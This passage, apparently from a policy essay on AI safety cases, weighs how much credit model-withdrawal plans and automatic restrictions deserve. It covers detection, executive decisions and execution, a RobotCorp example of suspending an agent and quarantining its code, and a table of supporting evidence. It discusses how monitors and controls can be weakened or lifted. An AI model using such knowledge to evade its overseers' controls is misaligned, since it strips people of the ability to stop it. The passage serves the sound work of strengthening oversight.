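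Automatic restrictions also leave people with important decisions. Bridges and colleagues value human responders partly because responders can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown. But someone at the company can also raise the monitor's threshold after too many complaints, or lift the restriction the next morning. If executives can make these changes on their own, the safety case can credit the restriction only with the harm it prevents before they can lift it.

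The best policy would combine parts of all three. Automatic restrictions should get credit for the dangers the developer has tested them against. For a withdrawal that executives have to choose, drills can support the figures for detection and execution, but a reviewer also needs evidence about the decision itself. Until the developer provides some, the whole withdrawal should get no credit, because its chance of success is the product of the chances of detection, decision and execution, and good drill results cannot make up for a decision that executives may never make.

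### Evidence that would earn credit

The RobotCorp safety case by Barrett and colleagues describes a useful test in which the company triggers a real alarm and runs the whole procedure. The company records how long the agent takes to suspend, whether the quarantine catches all the code it should catch, and how often the alarm sounds when nothing is wrong. Barrett and colleagues list this evidence as still to be gathered. A developer of a hosted model could run the same test on some of its traffic with its cloud partners.

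| Evidence | What it supports | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with planted problems | Detection | The real danger may be one that nobody planted |
| Timed withdrawal drills, including cloud partners | Execution | Nobody loses revenue in a drill |
| A tested fallback for hospitals and other critical customers | The decision, because withdrawal does less harm | The fallback may share the flaw |
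| A named decision-maker who did not approve the release, and a deputy | The decision | The chief executive may overrule them |
| Clear rights to suspend a dangerous model in contracts with customers and cloud companies | The decision and execution | The company may choose not to use them |
| A public record of every trigger met and the company's response | The decision and whether withdrawals hold | The company may define triggers narrowly |
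| Published conditions for the model's return, checked by outsiders | Whether withdrawals hold | The company may change the conditions |

The named decision-maker and the public record deserve the most weight because they bear on the decision, where the invented figures varied most. A decision-maker outside the company would be more convincing still, if it met the tests of independence. The record should include partial restrictions, which happen more often than full withdrawals, so a developer could build up cases faster. A reviewer should give less weight to restrictions that cost the company little, since they do not show what it would do with a flagship model.

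A voluntary record may make the industry look better than it is. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes a formal process for withdrawing AI systems, which includes reviewing what went wrong and making someone responsible for the risk that remains. It warns that without legal protection for honest reporting, the organisations with the least to hide would be the most likely to take part. Reviewers should therefore not use a few volunteers' records to predict how other developers would behave.

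Arrangements for withdrawing a model can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, explains that a protective barrier's reliability depends partly on finding hidden faults before it is next needed. In a withdrawal plan, the named decision-maker may have left the company, or the developer may have retired the fallback model. Regular tests would find such faults, so the plan should lose its credit if the developer stops running them.

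Credit should also lapse when circumstances change. In the RobotCorp example, the agent loses the right to add code to the product whenever the company changes the model version, the supporting software or the agent's permissions, and regains it only after new tests. For a model in public use, a reviewer should also reassess the credit when revenue or the number of critical customers passes an agreed level. Otherwise a developer could keep a 52% credit after growth in revenue or critical customers had cut the true reduction to 22%.
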